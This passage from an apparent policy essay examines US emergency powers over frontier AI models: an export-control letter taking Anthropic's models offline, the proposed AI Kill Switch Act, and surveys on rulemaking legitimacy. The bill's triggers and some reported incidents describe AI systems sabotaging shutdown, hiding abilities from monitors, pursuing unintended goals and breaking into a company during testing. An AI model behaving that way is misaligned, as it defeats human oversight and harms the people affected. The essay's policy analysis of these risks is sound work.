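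The government's best argument is that some of a model's answers could count as exports of controlled technology. The export regulations define "technology" to include information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, such as certain tools for cyberattacks. If an American engineer emailed a foreign spy the missing piece of such a tool, the law could treat the email as an export. It would be odd if the same information became exempt because a model wrote it. Rozenshtein thinks the definition arguably covers some answers from AI models. Neither Anthropic nor the government can know in advance which answers will be dangerous, so officials could say they had to block access altogether. But that justification holds only if Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, which the two sides disputed.

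The government could also cite distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another model. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. A foreign company with enough access might gain much of a model's ability without obtaining its weights.

The best argument against the government is that BIS had long taken the opposite position. In advisory opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software over the internet isn't an export if the user doesn't receive the underlying technology or source code. Companies relied on those opinions, which were still on the bureau's website when the letter went out. In a 2016 rule, BIS also said that merely having "potential access" to technology doesn't count as a release.

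Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers the distillation argument with a comparison to ordinary software. The deemed export rule covers source code, which programmers write and read, but excludes object code, the version a computer runs. A skilled person can sometimes work backwards from object code to something like the source, but this doesn't make handing over object code a deemed export. There seems little reason to treat a model's answers differently because someone could slowly use them to copy the model.

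The House also seems to have thought the law didn't cover remote use. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS the power to regulate it. The vote isn't conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt, but it doesn't help the government's case.

Legion also raised the possibility that Fable and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some trade restrictions. Harvard Law Review treats that protection as part of sanctions law but not of the export regulations. However, the part of the 2018 act that Lutnick cited forbids controls on anything "described in section 1702(b)", which contains the protection. If a court agreed that a chatbot's answers are informational materials, the order would probably lose one of its two legal bases.

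The critics have the better reading of the law on mere access. The argument about dangerous answers is more serious, but it supports a narrower order, aimed at particular kinds of output or particular countries. Lutnick's letter named the models and didn't identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone build. Since *Loper Bright*, a court would decide for itself what "release" means. Three contrary opinions from the same bureau would make the government's new reading harder to accept.

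### Why no court decided

Anthropic had the most obvious reason to sue, but it complied with the order and negotiated. It was already in court over the Defense Department's "supply chain risk" label, and a few weeks earlier it had filed confidentially to go public. It presumably valued getting Fable back online quickly more than setting a legal precedent.

Legion sued instead. Its software developers included Canadians working from Canada, so the order applied directly to its employees. The company said losing Fable had done it "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm because competitors would move ahead while it waited, according to *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted in The Star. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion asked a federal court in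 Washington to vacate the order and planned to request a temporary block in the meantime.

*Legion LegalTech v. United States* could have produced the first decision on whether access to a model is an export. The government would probably have argued first that the APA exemption barred much of the suit. Legion's claim that the department had exceeded its statutory powers might have survived that argument. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion filed, and Legion dropped the case once access returned, so the court never decided these questions.

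One of its lawyers said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports. That question will come up again if the department sends another letter. Even under the APA, the truck drivers needed 45 days to win a lasting suspension of a rule. An 18-day order can easily achieve its purpose and end before a judge considers it, especially if the company that received it would rather settle.

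### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Commerce Department had used the same 2018 statute to regulate AI models before, and much more openly. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it issued an interim final rule, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, that restricted exports of model weights and advanced chips.

| | AI Diffusion Rule | Letter to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Date | January 2025 | 12 June 2026 |
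| Form | Published interim final rule | Private letter |
| Whom it covered | All exporters of the listed items | One company |
| What it controlled in AI models | Weights of the most advanced closed models | The two models, including remote use |
| Time to comply | About four months for most requirements | Hours |
| How it ended | The next administration abandoned it before most companies had to comply | The department withdrew it after 18 days |

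Under the rule, companies could read the requirements, work out whether their products were covered and tell the department what was wrong with it. The rule also capped chip exports to many countries, which gave companies much to object to. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have "stifled American innovation". Mayer Brown describes the result as a policy of not enforcing the rule. The administration promised a replacement but did not say what form it would take or when it would arrive, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

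The rule's fate shows a weakness of interim rules with long compliance periods. The four months companies had to prepare also gave a new government time to drop the rule before it had much effect.

But dropping the Diffusion Rule left the department with fewer legal options in 2026. The rule would have created a category for model weights on the government's list of controlled items. According to Harvard Law Review, the department probably couldn't rely on the list without that category, so it turned to a regulation about military intelligence. Even the Diffusion Rule wouldn't have settled the argument about Fable, because it didn't cover people who only used a model over the internet.

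Mayer Brown suggests a middle option. BIS could identify the technical abilities that concern it and publish a control in its temporary category for new technologies. Every developer could then see the limit. This would take longer than writing a letter but, because of the APA exemption, probably much less time than an ordinary rulemaking.

### Voluntary cooperation or de facto licensing?

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing of new models and specified that it created no licensing requirement. The letter gave other developers reason to question how voluntary the testing was.

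On 26 June OpenAI announced its new model, GPT-5.6, but released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had requested the limited release. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) treats this sequence as de facto government approval.

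*The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) used the licensing label before OpenAI got its approval. Critics include the left-leaning Center for American Progress and the libertarian Cato Institute, which objected to the lack of a reasoned and transparent process. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result "the worst version" of licensing, because the government acted after the model's release and without any agreed threshold for danger.

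Some of these critics accept that the government may need to stop a dangerous model. The Center for American Progress says the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It is more worried about what a president could do with an unwritten power to decide who gets a model first. An administration could secretly approve one company's product and hold back a competitor's, or secretly give its own party early access before an election. The think tank has no evidence that this has happened. But in early August the administration reportedly finished its framework for voluntary testing and declined to publish it, so outsiders can't check whether it would prevent such abuses.

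The government describes the arrangement as cooperation. Lutnick wrote in his 26 June letter that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic publicly promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to lend staff and computing power for the tests. It described this as an extension of almost two years of joint work.

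When a congressman asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily, Kessler answered that the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict models whose developers don't follow the path in the executive order, and that companies now know this. He expected more rules on the release of advanced models, but said he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

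That answer largely proves the critics' point. No law forbids an American company to release a model without permission, and a developer with no foreign users could probably ignore the threat of an export order. But every leading developer has foreign users and employs foreign engineers, and none can quickly check the nationality of millions of people, so the threat applies to its whole product. Calling this "licensing" is still slightly generous, since a licence applicant normally knows what test it has to pass and can appeal if it fails.

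Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the department increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the bureau's policies rather than pay for more enforcement.

### What the speed achieved

The order was extremely effective at stopping access to the models. Both were offline within hours, Anthropic strengthened a safeguard within three weeks, and at least one competitor became more careful about its next release. No interim final rule could have done this so quickly. If Fable had been about to give foreign spies a new weapon, that speed might have mattered a great deal.

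It is much less clear that the order made anyone safer. If Anthropic's tests were right, an attacker could have got the same help from several other models throughout the 18 days. Meanwhile, people who defend computer systems lost access to both models, and so did Britain's AI Security Institute, which was evaluating them. The new filter may be an improvement, but Anthropic might have built it just as quickly after a private warning. If Sacks is right that the company refused to act on such a warning, the order looks more justified. The government could support his account by publishing its messages to Anthropic.

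Some secrecy was reasonable, since nobody should publish instructions for bypassing a safeguard. The department could have left those out and still explained which ability it was worried about, why Fable was different from other models, and what Anthropic had to fix. Italy's regulator gave its legal reasons in the same document that restricted ChatGPT. That order would lapse unless the board ratified it within 30 days, while Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice".

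Other developers therefore learned that the department could take a model offline, but not what would make it do so. Anthropic, which had called for a power to block unsafe models, wanted Congress to create that power, with a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

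## Emergency powers written in advance

Congress could pass a statute that lets a regulator stop a dangerous AI model and settles most of what the June letter to Anthropic left open. The statute would have to specify what must happen before officials can act, who decides, what they can order, when the order ends, and how the company can challenge it in court. Legislators can spend months on these questions if they take them up before an emergency. When an emergency comes, the official won't have to argue that there is good cause for skipping the usual procedure, because Congress will have already approved a faster one.

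Congress has written emergency powers into law before. OSHA's power to issue emergency workplace standards has a poor record in court, but a similar power to ban new drugs has worked much better.

### How temporary drug bans work

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five schedules, and crimes involving schedule I drugs carry the harshest penalties. To add a drug through the ordinary process, the Attorney General must get a scientific evaluation from the health secretary (who can veto the addition), weigh eight factors, and hold a rulemaking with a chance for a hearing. By the early 1980s this typically took 6 to 12 months. Chemists exploited the delay by slightly altering a banned drug and selling the new version until the government banned that too.

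In 1984 Congress added a faster, temporary procedure. Under the current version in the U.S. Code's *Title 21*, it has four steps:

1. The Attorney General finds that putting the drug in schedule I is "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". This requires looking at only three of the eight factors: the pattern of abuse, its scale, and the risk to public health.
2. The Attorney General publishes a notice with the grounds for the ban and sends it to the health secretary, who can comment but can't veto it.
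3. After at least 30 days, the Attorney General can issue the order. There is no hearing, and the statute doesn't require public comment.
4. The order expires after two years. The Attorney General can extend it by up to one year, but only if proceedings for a permanent ban have begun.

The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) exercises this power for the Attorney General and usually takes longer than 30 days. On 15 December 2025 it gave notice that it would issue an order banning bromazolam, a sedative, on or after 14 January 2026 (DEA, 2025). It published the order on 16 March, 91 days after the notice (DEA, 2026). Preparing the notice also takes time. On 6 July 2026 the DEA gave notice that it would ban three substances related to the opioid 7-OH, based on an analysis dated May. The procedure is fast for American rulemaking, but an AI regulator that needed to act within days would have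 to do without the 30-day notice.

The expiry date seems to make the agency finish its work. The temporary ban on CUMYL-PEGACLONE, a synthetic version of cannabis, was due to end on 12 December 2025. The DEA proposed a permanent ban only one day earlier, which allowed it to extend the temporary one for a year. By contrast, agencies faced no such deadline for the major interim rules in GAO's 2026 study, and they never issued a final version of more than half of them.

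The DEA has also used the power against a whole class of drugs. In December 2017 it gave notice of a temporary ban on "fentanyl-related substances", so that chemists couldn't evade the ban by changing a molecule (DEA, 2017). The ban took effect in February 2018, and Congress extended it several times before making it permanent in 2025. An expiry date therefore forces elected officials to vote if they want to keep an emergency measure, but it doesn't guarantee that the measure will end.

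### What the Supreme Court approved

Daniel and Lyrissa Touby made a stimulant called Euphoria in a home laboratory while the drug was under a temporary ban. After their convictions, they argued that Congress had unconstitutionally handed its lawmaking power to the Attorney General. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected their argument on 20 May 1991.

Congress can let an official fill in the details of a law if it provides an "intelligible principle" to follow. In *Daniel Touby et ux. v. United States*, Justice O'Connor (1991) wrote that the "imminent hazard" standard clearly met this test. The Toubys argued that Congress must give more specific guidance when breaking the official's rule is a crime. The Court didn't decide whether they were right, because it found the statute specific enough even if they were. Besides considering the three factors and giving notice, the Attorney General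 had to make the usual findings for schedule I, such as that the drug had a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use.

The Toubys also objected that the Attorney General could both ban a drug and prosecute people for making it. The Court replied that the Constitution divides power between the branches of government, not among officials within one branch. By that reasoning, Congress could let a single department write and enforce an emergency AI order, even if a second opinion would be wise.

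The most troubling part of the statute is that a temporary order "is not subject to judicial review". The Court accepted this partly because people could challenge a permanent ban in court, so the clause delayed their case by at most 18 months. It also reasoned that anyone facing criminal charges could challenge the temporary order as a defence.

Neither reason would help an AI company much. In 2012 Congress doubled the maximum length of a temporary ban to three years, and a frontier model might be obsolete long before such a ban ended. The second reason protects only people who disobey. A company that obeyed an order to shut down its model would have no case to defend, and few companies would risk large penalties just to get a hearing. The Constitution may allow Congress to copy this clause for AI, but letting companies challenge orders quickly in court would be much fairer.

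### California's emergency regulations

California has a general emergency procedure that any state agency can use if it already has power over the subject. The agency must show, with specific facts, that an emergency calls for immediate action to avoid serious harm. Convenience or speculation is not enough. If the agency knew about the problem early enough to use the ordinary procedure, it must explain why it didn't.

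The agency normally notifies interested people at least five working days before it files the regulation, though it can skip this step if the danger is too immediate to wait. The Office of Administrative Law, a state office that checks regulations against the law, then has 10 calendar days to approve or reject it. The public can comment during the first five of those days. An agency with a draft ready can therefore have a binding regulation in about two and a half weeks, or in 10 days if it skips the notice.

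The regulation lasts 180 days. The agency can readopt it twice, for up to 90 days each time, if it has made substantial progress towards an ordinary regulation. The emergency regulation lapses after about a year unless the agency has finished the ordinary process, which includes public comment. A court can also strike it down if the facts the agency gave don't amount to an emergency.

This design seems better than the federal interim final rule. Someone outside the agency checks the claim of an emergency before the regulation takes effect, and the check takes days, while a typical White House review takes two and a half months. The agency also loses its regulation if it leaves comments unanswered for too long.

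### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed federal proposal for emergency power over AI is H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The details below come from the text Lieu's office posted (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026), which is dated ten days before the bill was introduced.

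The bill covers AI systems that used more than $100 million of computing power in development, measured at American cloud prices. It applies to companies that offer such a system through an online service and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year, acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). A company that earns nothing from a model and lets people download it would probably fall outside the bill. This makes some sense, since nobody can remotely shut down a downloaded copy.

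The secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
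- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming", in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, or other structured testing.

This trigger is both too narrow and too broad. It is too narrow because an incident must already have happened. If researchers discovered that a public model could help terrorists make a biological weapon, the secretary couldn't order anything until the model misbehaved on its own or somebody used it to do enormous damage. The June order against Anthropic followed a report that researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards, and nothing on the public record about Fable looks like a covered incident. Yet *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as an answer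 to the problem that led to that order.

It is broad because three of the four kinds of incident require no harm. AI agents often do things that nobody intended. Lieu cites one that deleted a software company's entire production database in April. That would arguably count as a loss of control if the system were large enough to be covered, and a far more trivial mistake might too. A secretary could therefore probably find an excuse to act against a disfavoured company.

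### What the secretary could order

An order would have to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The secretary could order the company to suspend particular accounts, cut off all users, stop the system from producing answers, or shut it down. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and records of its activity, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied, which CISA would then check. The secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence first, but wouldn't need their agreement.

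*AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026) describes the response as "graduated by design", with a shutdown only as a last resort. The text is a little weaker, because the secretary is only asked to consider a graduated system, including slowing a model down or disabling one ability, when writing rules about what companies must be able to do. The emergency order itself only has to be proportionate.

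A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The order would stay in force throughout. The company could also go to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days, and the bill doesn't require it to ask the secretary first.

The bill doesn't specify whether the court could suspend an order while it considers the case. But unlike the export-control statute, it doesn't exempt the department from the APA, so a company could presumably ask for a stay in the usual way and argue that the order was arbitrary. Anthropic would have had much stronger grounds for a lawsuit under this bill than it had in June.

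The most serious omission is a time limit. An order would last until the secretary lifted it or a court intervened. The secretary would have to report to Congress on the incident and the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and doesn't require a public version. A company that fixed the problem in a week would have no right to a fresh decision, since its 48 hours to ask for one would have passed. The bill could easily make orders expire after, say, 30 days and allow renewal only if the secretary publishes reasons.

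A company that defied an order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day, after notice and a chance for a hearing. That is almost 15 times the daily revenue of a company that only just meets the bill's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue. Penalties for other violations could reach $2 million a day.

The bill also creates a rulemaking problem. The requirement to maintain a shutdown capability would depend on rules that the secretary must issue within 90 days of enactment, but the median American rulemaking takes 401 days. The bill contains no exemption from notice and comment, and courts don't accept a congressional deadline alone as good cause for skipping it. CISA might well have to defend an interim final rule in court before it could enforce the requirement. Congress could avoid this by adding one sentence, as it did in 2015 when it told the Attorney General to control certain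 newly approved medicines by interim final rule "without requiring the Attorney General to demonstrate good cause therefor".

### The sponsors' case and the security objections

Lieu's best argument is that the procedure should exist before an emergency begins, which seems right even if the bill's own procedure needs work. In Lieu's view, the government had to rely for its June order on a trade law that didn't define which risks justify action and gave officials no milder option than taking the models offline everywhere. Lieu also cites a poll in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems. Whether the Secretary of Homeland Security should decide when companies use that ability is a different question.

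Critics think the bill would make AI systems less secure. An opinion piece in CyberScoop, *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, compares the bill to a chip that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt communications while guaranteeing the government access. Within a year, researchers had found a flaw that let others exploit that access. A mandatory off switch might likewise give attackers a way to disable AI systems that banks, power grids and water companies rely on. The article adds that foreign governments may not want to buy AI that Washington can have turned off.

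The comparison with the Clipper chip is weak because that chip gave the government its own means of access, whereas this bill would leave the company in control of the switch. Leading developers can already turn off the models they host, as Anthropic did within hours in June, so requiring them to keep that ability doesn't obviously create a new weakness. It would if CISA's rules demanded a remote connection or one standard mechanism for every company.

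The worry about critical infrastructure is stronger. If a hospital system or a power company depends on a model, turning it off suddenly could do more harm than the incident. The bill directs the secretary to consider this risk, and the possibility of switching to a backup, when writing the rules. It should also require the secretary to consider both before an order is issued.

CyberScoop also objects that revenue and computing power are poor measures of danger, and that the exemption for testing excludes the incidents that prompted the bill. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) notes that the government would still depend on the company to carry out the order, and that future models may become able to bypass the switch.

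The bill's prospects are uncertain. It had 12 cosponsors by 19 October, two of them Republicans, according to PRIA's *AI Kill Switch Act*. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats have just elected as their caucus chair, wants to pass it before this Congress ends in early January, because after that a member would have to reintroduce it.

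Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned a bill requiring a shutdown mechanism for AI, Stanciuc (2026) reported in September in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. The article also reported that senators of both parties expected no AI law soon. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," said Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. If Warner is right, Congress may not write emergency powers until an emergency has begun.

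### Getting the facts quickly

An official can't use an emergency power without knowing that something has gone wrong. The Kill Switch Act would give companies 15 days to report a covered incident, which is slow for an emergency statute.

A separate bill would shorten this. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about a reportable event, or a shorter period set by the department if the event posed an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. The department would then have 48 hours to inform congressional leaders about the most urgent reports. Moran introduced the bill, H.R. 9477, on 25 June 2026, and the House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee.

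The list of reportable events is better suited to prevention than the Kill Switch Act's trigger. It includes theft of a model's weights, the discovery that a model could help people make biological weapons or carry out serious cyberattacks, and near misses in which only luck prevented harm. The testing exemption is also narrower, because a developer would still have to report a model that tried to evade human control during a test if the behaviour suggested it might do the same in normal use.

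The bill is weak as an emergency measure. The department would have 180 days to decide which models and developers the bill covers, and it couldn't order anyone to withdraw a model. Nor could any government use a report "to regulate" the developer that sent it. An exception for responding to risks to national security or public safety should allow an emergency order under another law, but a company would surely dispute whether the order was a response or regulation. The restriction on using reports is still defensible, because developers will report more candidly if they don't expect their reports to be used against them.

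Three states already have laws on frontier AI, and they too are mainly about information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. State Senator Scott Wiener proposed it after the governor vetoed a tougher bill that would have made large companies liable for harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmaker Pushes AI Firms to Release Safety Policies* (2025). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report incidents and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect on the same day, is the first state law to require annual independent audits,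 starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

State officials can therefore learn about a dangerous incident within days and penalise a company that hides it. None of the three laws seems to let them order a company to take a model offline, restrict a feature or delay a release.

| Power | Trigger | Speed | Duration | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
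| Temporary drug ban | Imminent hazard to public safety | At least 30 days after notice | Two years, plus one | No direct challenge, but a defence to prosecution |
| California emergency regulation | Need for immediate action to avoid serious harm | Up to 10 days for state review, usually after five working days' warning | 180 days, plus two renewals of 90 | State office first, then courts |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | A covered incident has occurred | Immediate order | No limit | Reconsideration within five days of a request, and the D.C. Circuit |
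| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Dangerous event, ability or near miss | Report within seven days, or sooner | Permanent duty | Hearing before a penalty |
| SB 53 (California) | Critical safety incident | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Permanent duty | Court decides on penalties |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Critical safety incident | Report within 72 hours | Permanent duty from 2027 | Ordinary courts |
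| SB 315 (Illinois) | Audits need no incident | Audit once a year | Permanent duty, with audits from 2028 | Ordinary courts |

### Rules on standby

An agency with the necessary statutory authority could also prepare by itself. It could propose an emergency rule now, take and answer comments, and issue a final rule that stays dormant until a defined event occurs. It wouldn't need good cause, because the public would have commented before the rule bound anyone. When the emergency came, officials would only have to decide whether the event had happened.

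Suppose the rule applied whenever government testers confirmed that one technique could extract working instructions for attacking a power grid from several companies' models. Every developer above a certain size would then have 72 hours to block the technique or limit the model to customers whose identity it had checked. The duty would end after 90 days unless the testers confirmed that the danger remained. Unlike an order under the Kill Switch Act, the rule would cover developers that the agency hadn't identified, and it could take effect before an attack.

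California's vehicle regulator did something close to this when it suspended Cruise's permits under regulations it already had. The FCC also benefited from having asked for comments on AI-generated voices before the fake Biden calls.

The agency would have to specify its emergency measures in the standby rule. It couldn't provide for "whatever measures are necessary" and fill in the details later, because the public would have had no chance to comment on those details. The D.C. Circuit rejected a similar shortcut in the airport case.

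But a specific rule may not fit the emergency that occurs. Few people writing an AI rule in 2024 would have planned for a chatbot that digitally undressed millions of strangers in images it posted publicly. The thresholds would also go out of date quickly, and revising them would normally require another round of comments. A company might design its product to narrowly avoid triggering the rule.

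Standby rules look most useful for duties that would help in almost any AI accident, such as preserving records, giving government testers access to the model, and reporting every day until the problem is fixed. Technical requirements would be harder to write in advance because an agency would have little to build on. CyberScoop notes that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre hasn't finished its security standards for AI agents.

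A company could challenge a standby rule as soon as the agency issued it, although a court might decide that the case was premature. An early lawsuit would be useful because judges could settle whether the agency had the power to make the rule before an emergency arose. The main drawback is that the agency has to start long before it needs the rule. If it published a proposal in December 2026 and took the median 401 days, it would finish in early 2028.

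## What speed does to public trust

A court can uphold an emergency rule that people still see as an abuse of power. Lawyers have long assumed that skipping public comment makes this reaction more likely. Experiments suggest they are right, but that the effect is small and people care much more about what a rule does. The American experiments described here used ordinary rules, such as a retirement age for airline pilots, so they are only indirect evidence about an AI emergency.

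### Comment as a substitute for elections

Voters can't remove the officials who write most federal rules. In *Democratizing Rule Development*, Sant'Ambrogio and Staszewski argue that public comment partly makes up for this, because an agency has to consider what people tell it and give a reasoned answer. The D.C. Circuit went further in 1981, writing that a decision made after considering all affected interests would have legitimacy "based on the same principle as legislation".

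*Valuing Administrative Democracy* (Feinstein and Walters, 2026) contrasts this theory with one the Supreme Court now favours. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Court traced agencies' legitimacy to a chain of command running up to the President, "on whom all the people vote". If that is right, an agency that skips public comment loses little legitimacy as long as it does what the President wants.

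The law professor Nicholas Bagley doubts that the public cares much about procedure. He thinks lawyers attribute their own anxieties to ordinary people, who are "mercifully unaware" of debates over how agencies make rules. This is plausible, since few people could say whether a given rule went through public comment.

The people who comment are also a poor sample of the electorate. According to *Public Pressure*, a study of mass comment campaigns, 100 organisations mobilised more than 80 percent of all public comments. Most commenters supported draft policies under Obama and opposed them under Trump, which the study attributes to the partisan leanings of the groups that recruited them.

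Public comment is therefore not much like an election, but it might still reassure people who never use it, because they like knowing that they could, or that someone affected by a rule can object. Researchers can test this by describing the same decision to different people and changing only the procedure.

### What people accept as legitimate

In *Legitimizing Agencies*, Feinstein (2024) had 9,078 Americans each read about one decision: a ban on most loans with annual interest above 36 percent, a ten-hour daily limit on truckers' work, or permission for power plants to release 10 percent more pollution. Half of the participants had voted for Trump in 2020 and half for Biden.

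Some people read that the agency had invited comments, spent months considering them and explained why it disagreed with some. Others read that expert staff had written the policy and that politicians couldn't fire them for disagreeing. Others read that the President had called for the policy and the White House had approved it. A comparison group read a neutral description of how agencies make regulations. Everyone then rated how strongly they agreed that the decision was legitimate, on a seven-point scale. The table shows how each description changed the average rating, compared with the neutral one.

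| Decision | Public comment | Expert staff | Presidential control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on high-interest loans | +0.15 | +0.22 | −0.27 |
| Limit on truckers' hours | +0.11 | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Looser pollution limits | +0.13 | +0.23 | +0.16 |

All three effects of expertise were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce differences that large. None of the effects of comment met the usual 5 percent threshold individually, but they were all in the same direction, and the effect became significant in one analysis that combined the three decisions.

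Feinstein added the neutral description later and surveyed the people who read it in 2023, a year after the rest, which weakens the comparison. Compared with a shorter description from 2022, comment raised ratings by 0.16 to 0.28 points, but people may take a longer text as a sign of a more careful agency. In both comparisons, comment raised ratings by less than a third of a point.

The decision itself mattered far more than the procedure. People rated the pollution decision about two points lower than the other two, whatever procedure they read about. Feinstein suspects this is because the policy was unpopular, and cites a poll in which 80 percent of Americans wanted stricter limits on power plants. Public comment had no detectable effect on whether people supported a policy. At most, it seems to have made some people more willing to accept a decision they disliked.

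Party loyalty could also affect ratings more than public comment did. Trump voters rated the trucking and pollution decisions about 0.5 to 0.6 points higher when they read that President Trump had influenced them, and the trucking decision about 0.4 points lower when they read that President Biden had. Biden voters similarly gave the ban on high-interest loans a lower rating when they read that Trump had influenced it. In many other combinations of voter, president and decision, the president's influence made no clear difference.

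These results suggest that the public would judge an emergency AI rule mainly by what it did and who was behind it. A power to switch off dangerous systems would probably start with public support, judging by the poll Representative Lieu cites. That support might fall once an order took away a model people used every day. An order signed by a cabinet secretary, like the June letter to Anthropic, also risks looking like the President's personal decision, which would please mainly the President's own voters.

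### Refusing comments openly

Feinstein's experiment probably understates, in one respect, how much an interim final rule harms public trust. The comparison group read nothing about public comments, so they could have assumed that the agency took some. But an agency that issues an interim final rule has to announce that it skipped that step.

There is some evidence that an agency can damage a rule's legitimacy by announcing that it skipped fair procedures. Ruder and Woods (2020), in *Procedural Fairness and the Legitimacy of Agency Rulemaking*, ran a survey experiment on food and drug rules. As Feinstein and Walters summarise it, the experiment gave little support to the idea that fair procedures are enough to make a rule legitimate, but people could think less of a rule if they learned that the agency had deliberately skipped them.

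Feinstein and Walters ran two experiments, both about a proposal to raise the retirement age for airline pilots from 65 to 75. In the first, 4,050 people read one of nine descriptions of how the Federal Aviation Administration made its decision. They then answered eight questions on qualities such as the agency's fairness, trustworthiness and accountability, and the researchers averaged their answers into a score from 1 to 7.

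| What the agency did | Average score |
|---|---|
| Wrote the policy and published it | 4.42 |
| Invited comments | 4.57 |
| Sought out groups that might not otherwise comment | 4.88 |
| Held a mediated discussion among interested groups | 4.88 |
| Held that discussion, then took and answered comments | 5.05 |

Inviting comments raised the score by only 0.15 points, just short of statistical significance. It had no clear effect on whether people considered the agency's process legitimate or fair. But it did make them see the agency as more responsive to people like them and judge an airline more harshly for defying the rule. An AI developer that ignored an emergency rule might therefore get a little more public sympathy if nobody had been able to comment on the rule first.

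In their second experiment, Feinstein and Walters showed 1,800 people six pairs of procedures and asked which of each pair they preferred. For some procedures, they told people openly that the agency "does not accept comments on the proposal from outside people or groups". People chose those procedures 38.6 percent of the time, compared with 51.5 percent for procedures with ordinary comment and 59.9 percent for those in which the agency also sought out groups that might not otherwise respond.

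The gap of 13 percentage points and the gap of 0.15 points on a seven-point scale measure different things, so they can't be compared directly, even though the first looks much more serious. Putting two procedures side by side makes people notice a difference they might barely register in a news story. The wording was also harsher than anything in a typical interim final rule, which at least allows late comments.

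Neither of these experiments tested a rule that takes effect before the public can comment, so they can't show how much trust late comments would recover. Several European studies of citizens' panels, reviewed by Feinstein and Walters, found that a decision loses legitimacy when the government asks a panel for recommendations and then departs from them, although explaining why can repair some of the damage. An agency that invites late comments but never answers them could lose legitimacy in the same way among the people who wrote in.

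### How long people are willing to wait

The second experiment also varied how much time the procedure added, from 4 months to 102. People chose procedures that added 18 months almost as often (55.0 percent of the time) as those that added 4 months (56.8 percent). The share fell to 49.6 percent at 25 months and 40.7 percent at 51 months.

People also preferred a procedure with ordinary public comment to a four-month procedure with none, until the added delay reached roughly four years. Trump and Harris voters gave similar answers. Feinstein and Walters take these results as evidence against Bagley and the wider "abundance" movement, which blames excessive procedure for the government's failure to build enough housing and clean energy.

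It is good evidence that people don't want agencies to drop public comment from routine rules, but much weaker evidence about emergencies, because nobody is hurt by a delay in changing pilots' retirement age. The main argument for the change was that it would ease a pilot shortage and make flights cheaper. People willing to wait two years for that might feel very differently about a chatbot producing millions of sexualised images of strangers.

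The shortest delay offered was also four months, which is longer than most of the emergency rules described earlier took. Nobody had to choose between acting within days and waiting months. Most people would probably accept fast action against a harm they could see spreading and be less willing to accept it against a danger that only experts could explain, though neither experiment tested this.

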